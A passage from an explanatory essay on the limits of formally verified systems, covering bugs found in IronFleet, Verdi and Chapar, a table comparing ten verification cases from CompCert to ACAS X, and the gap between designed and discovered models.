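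IronFleet's tools could report that any program was correct, even one that asserted a falsehood. When the prover crashed, the build tool read the first message, which listed no errors, and ignored the next, which reported the crash. The prover did crash in practice, because the downloadable package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

IronFleet's specification also did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The program did ensure this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification lacked this requirement but said they already knew this and did not consider it a bug.

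The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because these protocols are notoriously difficult to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. A protocol proof might cover only a small share of a system's bugs. Those 12 bugs were about 2% of the 555 in the sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%.

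Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the bugs came from a tiny part of the trusted base. This is partly because they left operating systems, hardware and the core of the provers out of the study. Still, a few hundred lines at the edges of the proofs contained enough errors to crash servers and lose data, so those lines are a sensible place to start testing.

The researchers' test kit follows this approach. Three small programs run Verdi's shim layer without the verified code and check the proof's assumptions about messages and crash recovery. Another tool makes random changes to a program and reports any changed version that still passes verification, which may mean that the specification is too weak. The kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but it would probably do less well on a new system, because the researchers built it after studying these bugs.

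### What can go wrong with a short list of assumptions

A list of assumptions can be short because nobody thought of the missing ones. One Verdi crash started in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each log entry that a lagging server has missed, and each call uses some memory. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the leading server. The proof didn't cover memory use, so it didn't reveal this limit. Models also left out the moon at Thule and the timing differences behind Spectre. Because a model doesn't show what it leaves out, nobody can estimate $p_{\text{model}}$ by studying the model alone.

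Systems that share a model or a tool can also share its faults. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* cites a finding that Coq has had about one critical bug a year, and CompCert, Verdi and Chapar all depend on Coq. Chapar's shim layer also relied on a standard OCaml function that could keep part of a message after failing to send it, then send that part with a later message. Other verified systems use the same library and may have the same problem.

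Suppose 100 systems each have their own model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a serious error. The chance that all 100 models are sound is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the systems share one model with the same error rate, the chance that it is sound is 99%, but an error would affect all 100 systems. The expected number of faulty systems is one in both cases. Sharing lowers that number only if wider use leads people to find and fix more errors.

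Errors also enter where a chain changes from one formal language to another, or to an informal one. Cohn's swapped lines are an example, and so is the network in Chapar, where the algorithm's proof and the networking code were based on different descriptions of how messages travel. A longer chain can therefore be less reliable than a shorter one if it adds more of these changes. A chain inside one proof assistant, such as CakeML's, avoids many of them.

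### The ten cases compared

The table shows what each proof was meant to establish, what lay at the bottom of it, and what went wrong.

| Case | Property at the top | Lowest model | How people checked its fit | Errors found, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 | Software meets its specification | B code and descriptions of the software around it | Two translations into Ada, integration tests | None reported after the proof; an invalid rule in a later version of the proof tool |
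| Flushing line | Trains stay in separate, safe zones | Trains, track, brakes and drivers | Specialists reviewed each assumption | A possible fault in a braking calculation, found during the proof |
| CompCert | Compiled code does only what the source allows | Assembly instructions | Random tests, comparison with manuals | Wrong code from unproved stages; incomplete register lists in the model |
| seL4 | Kernel meets its specification and keeps programs apart | Processor instructions and memory, without timing | Tests and use on real boards | Late interrupts that the model excluded; timing leaks outside the model |
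| Windows drivers | Driver follows the kernel's rules | C code with a handwritten model of Windows | False alarms, planted bugs | Invalid passes from the old engine |
| Linux eBPF | Program uses only permitted memory | Arithmetic on fixed-width numbers | Review, comparison with CompCert's model of C | 27 bugs in the kernel's rules; 13 in the first proof checker |
| Neural networks | Output stays within a limit | Network computed with exact numbers | Networks altered to exploit rounding | Verifiers missed the altered behaviour |
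| Robot control | Robot stays close to its plan | Equations of motion with limited disturbances | Simulations and a short indoor flight | Robot left its bound in simulated wind that the model excluded |
| ACAS X | Advice prevents near collisions | Two aircraft under simple equations | Replays on the full system, designers' review | Harmful "do not climb" advice in the decision table |
| AI world models | AI keeps the risk of harm within a limit | Probabilistic models, ideally derived from physics | Not yet possible | None, because nobody has built the full system |

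A short or empty entry in the table's last column is weak evidence that a system has few errors, because the entries depend heavily on who was looking for them. Outside researchers tried hard to break CompCert, while the accounts of line 14's clean record and of the Flushing proof both come from CLEARSY. The neural-network failures were planted, and the evidence on robots is mostly from simulation.

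The cases are also a selective sample. Most are well-known projects that reached a result worth publishing, and abandoned proofs tend to produce fewer papers. No team built the same system both with and without proofs, so there is no direct measurement of how much the proofs improved safety.

Most errors found in CompCert and seL4 after the proofs were in unproved parts or in the lowest model, as in the study of distributed systems. The Windows and Linux cases show that the tool producing the proof can be the weak part, unless a separate proof covers it.

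### Models that people design and models they discover

The software cases have an advantage over the others because a processor's manual specifies what each instruction should do, and the manufacturer tries to make every chip comply. If a chip doesn't match its model, engineers can change either one. Chips of the same type also share a design, so testing a few provides evidence about millions.

If the wind is stronger than a robot's model allows, the error must be in the model, because nobody designed the wind. Engineers can sometimes change the surroundings to fit the model instead, for example by installing trip stops on a railway. This is harder to do in open air and even harder in an economy.

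The line between the two kinds of model isn't sharp, because designed things have physical properties that nobody specified, such as the timing differences that Spectre exploits. People also use designed things in unexpected ways. Smith imagines a refrigerator whose contract requires it to stay between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer who runs a toaster inside could complain that the refrigerator doesn't meet the contract. The supplier could exclude toasters, but nobody can list every misuse in advance.

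Smith expects models to work best in what Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where people can clearly define the relevant objects and relationships beforehand. Warehouse stock and flight paths near an airport are fairly systematic, but negotiations are not. Telephone companies can model their lines, and even how often people call, but not what the callers will say.

People can also react to a safeguard. Someone writing a hostile eBPF program can choose any instructions and data, but can't change how the processor adds numbers, and the proof can cover every choice. Someone trying to get a dangerous DNA sequence past a screening machine has more freedom. They can look for a sequence whose harm the model fails to predict, or split an order between suppliers that the model treats as unrelated. Even if the model had matched past orders for years, that would be little protection against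 a customer searching for cases it gets wrong.
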